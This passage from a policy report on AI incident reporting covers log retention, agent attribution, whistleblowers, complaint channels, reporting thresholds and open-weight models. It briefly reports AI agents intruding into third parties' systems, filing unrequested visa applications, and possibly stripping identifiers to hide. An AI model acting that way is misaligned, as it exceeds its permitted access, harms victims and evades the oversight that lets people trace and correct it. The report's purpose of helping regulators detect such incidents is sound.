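A full report depends on the records behind it. Kara recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve, and SAFE's draft lists prompts, records of the agent's steps, its calls to outside tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software that runs an agent can act as its flight recorder, because everything the agent does passes through it.

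The law also has to say how long companies must keep these records. Anthropic's model filed its first visa application in May 2026, and the company found the problem in late September. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 90 days, the May record would have been gone before anyone looked for it.

Kara also wants more reliable attribution, or ways to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had broken in but not which company was running it. If agents carried an identifier that outsiders could read, a victim could tell the agency which company to ask. An agent trying to hide might remove the identifier, so investigators would still need the developer's logs.

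Usage figures are easier to supply than logs, and they reveal less. California could ask for them in the quarterly summaries that large developers already send. Officials could calculate rough incident rates from the number of conversations, the hours that agents ran and the share of those hours spent with internet access. The totals should include internal testing, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

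### Employees, users and cross-checks

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Few people outside a company could tell whether an event met the state's definition, so a better form would ask what happened and leave the legal classification to staff.

Employees can see risks before they cause harm. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that, until harm occurs, California relies on whistleblowers to report specific risks in publicly released models, and that the law poorly defines which employees it protects. Requiring companies to report near misses would take some of the reporting burden off whistleblowers. Wei and Heim suggest letting people who fear retaliation report anonymously, but caution that anonymous reports are harder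 to verify because investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions.

Most users will never contact a government. In the consumer poll described earlier, people with a faulty product were eight times as likely to tell the shop or service provider as a public agency. Wei and Heim therefore recommend that AI companies set up their own channels for users' complaints, which China already requires. A regulator could require companies to forward complaints that describe a serious injury, and could check a sample of the rest.

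Regulators that combine sources can check each one against the others. If a victim reports an intrusion and the developer does not, the developer either missed it or noticed it but did not report it, and the regulator should be able to tell which from the developer's logs.

### Revising the thresholds

A threshold that suits 2026 may soon be out of date. Gailmard and colleagues recommend periodic reviews, expiry dates for mandates or powers for agencies to change the rules. They point to California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover newly sensitive information such as biometric data. Arnold and Llerena add that an agency should be able to drop events it has come to understand well. New York has given a new state office the power to write rules under the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*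 (2026).

Flexibility has drawbacks, though. CISA spent more than four years on the rule that would define a reportable cyber incident. Legislators can avoid that delay by putting a usable definition in the statute and letting the agency revise it later. Each revision also makes data from before and after it hard to compare, unless reporters apply both definitions for a few months.

### Three harms and who would catch them

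No single source works for every harm. The table applies the choices above to three that an AI regulator is likely to face.

| Harm | Who sees it first | Source likeliest to catch it | What that source misses | Second source to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm linked to a chatbot | The user, then relatives or a doctor | Active monitoring: a query of the developer's conversation logs | What the user did next, and conversations the detector does not recognise | Voluntary reports from families, doctors and coroners |
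| An agent's intrusion into a third party's system | Security staff at the developer or the victim | A mandated report from the developer | Intrusions the developer has not noticed, and agents it does not run | The victim's security logs and cyber incident reports |
| Biased decisions by a deployed system | Often nobody, though the organisation using the system holds the evidence | Active monitoring: an audit comparing decisions across groups | People who never applied, and groups the records do not identify | Complaints from applicants, and errors that staff caught in time |

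For self-harm, the developer's logs contain the conversation and the family knows the outcome, so a regulator can use family reports to test the developer's detector. Suppose families report 20 cases and agree to let investigators look up the conversations. If the detector had flagged 14 of them, it catches roughly 70 per cent of cases like these. It may do worse on cases that no family has connected to a chatbot.

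Mandated reporting is most useful for intrusions, because developers seem to have found most of the 2026 cases whose discoverer is known, and they usually hold the only record that identifies the agent. But most of the victims did not know that AI was involved, so a regulator can't take their silence as proof that nothing happened. The regulator would have to give them dates and network addresses from the developer's logs and ask them to search.

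Bias is the hardest of the three for a reporting scheme to detect. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 50 per cent of equally qualified applicants from another. Of every 60 people rejected in the first group, about 50 would have been rejected anyway, and none of the 60 can tell whether they are among the other ten. An auditor with 1,000 decisions from each group would find the gap easily, because a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. With only 100 decisions from each group, it would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

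The company that sells the tool may not have those decisions, so the auditor needs access to the employer's records. Staff can also help identify faults. An opinion article in Independent Australia proposes a public register of AI near misses, and one of its examples is a government system that wrongly flags hundreds of benefit applications before staff intervene. Those staff would know about the fault before anyone had lost a payment.

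Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that requiring reports of only a few severe events could direct scarce resources towards more speculative harms, but say this does not make existing risks such as bias less important. Their plan would probably leave much biased decision-making for voluntary reporters to identify. They are badly placed to see it, so audits would have to find the cases they miss.

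### Open-weight models

All three routes rely on somebody who keeps records and whom a regulator can find. There may be no such person for an open-weight model, which people can change and run privately. The developer can't see how others use their copies, and can't repair those copies, so even an honest developer would file few reports if required to report.

Thresholds based on computing power also leave gaps in mandated reporting. In January 2026 OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to meet California's definition of a frontier developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. California encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents with less powerful models. Yet a model trained with far less computing power can do real damage if someone gives it a browser and passwords. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how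 independently a system acts, where people deploy it and which tools it can use. They would also spread reporting across the whole supply chain.

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, called downstream reporting infeasible when it campaigned against an earlier version of New York's bill. The objection is fair if it means that developers can't report what happens on strangers' computers. New York's final agreement allows for this by letting a developer's report state its limitations when somebody else has modified the model. But the objection applies less to businesses that run agents themselves, or to cloud companies that rent out the machines.

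Suppose an open-weight model contributes to 1,000 harmful incidents in a year, of which 500 happen on rented cloud machines, 300 on businesses' own computers and 200 on criminals' computers. If cloud companies notice and report a fifth of the incidents on their machines, businesses report a tenth of theirs and criminals report none, the agency hears about 130, or 13 per cent. That is a low share, but the developer alone might have reported almost none.

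The most expensive feature of CISA's cyber rule is that millions of organisations would have to read it just to find out that it did not apply to them. Extending the reporting duty to every business that uses AI would repeat this problem. Legislators could instead limit the duty to cloud companies and to businesses whose agents can act on other people's systems. Criminals would still not report, and a worm that runs on its victims' own machines has no legitimate operator to report it.

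An agency can still investigate an open-weight model without anyone's permission. It can download the version everyone else uses, test it, and retest it after each popular modification. It can count downloads, although one download may serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. It can also put decoy computers on the internet and record what attacks them, which may be the only way to learn about an AI worm before its victims notice it.
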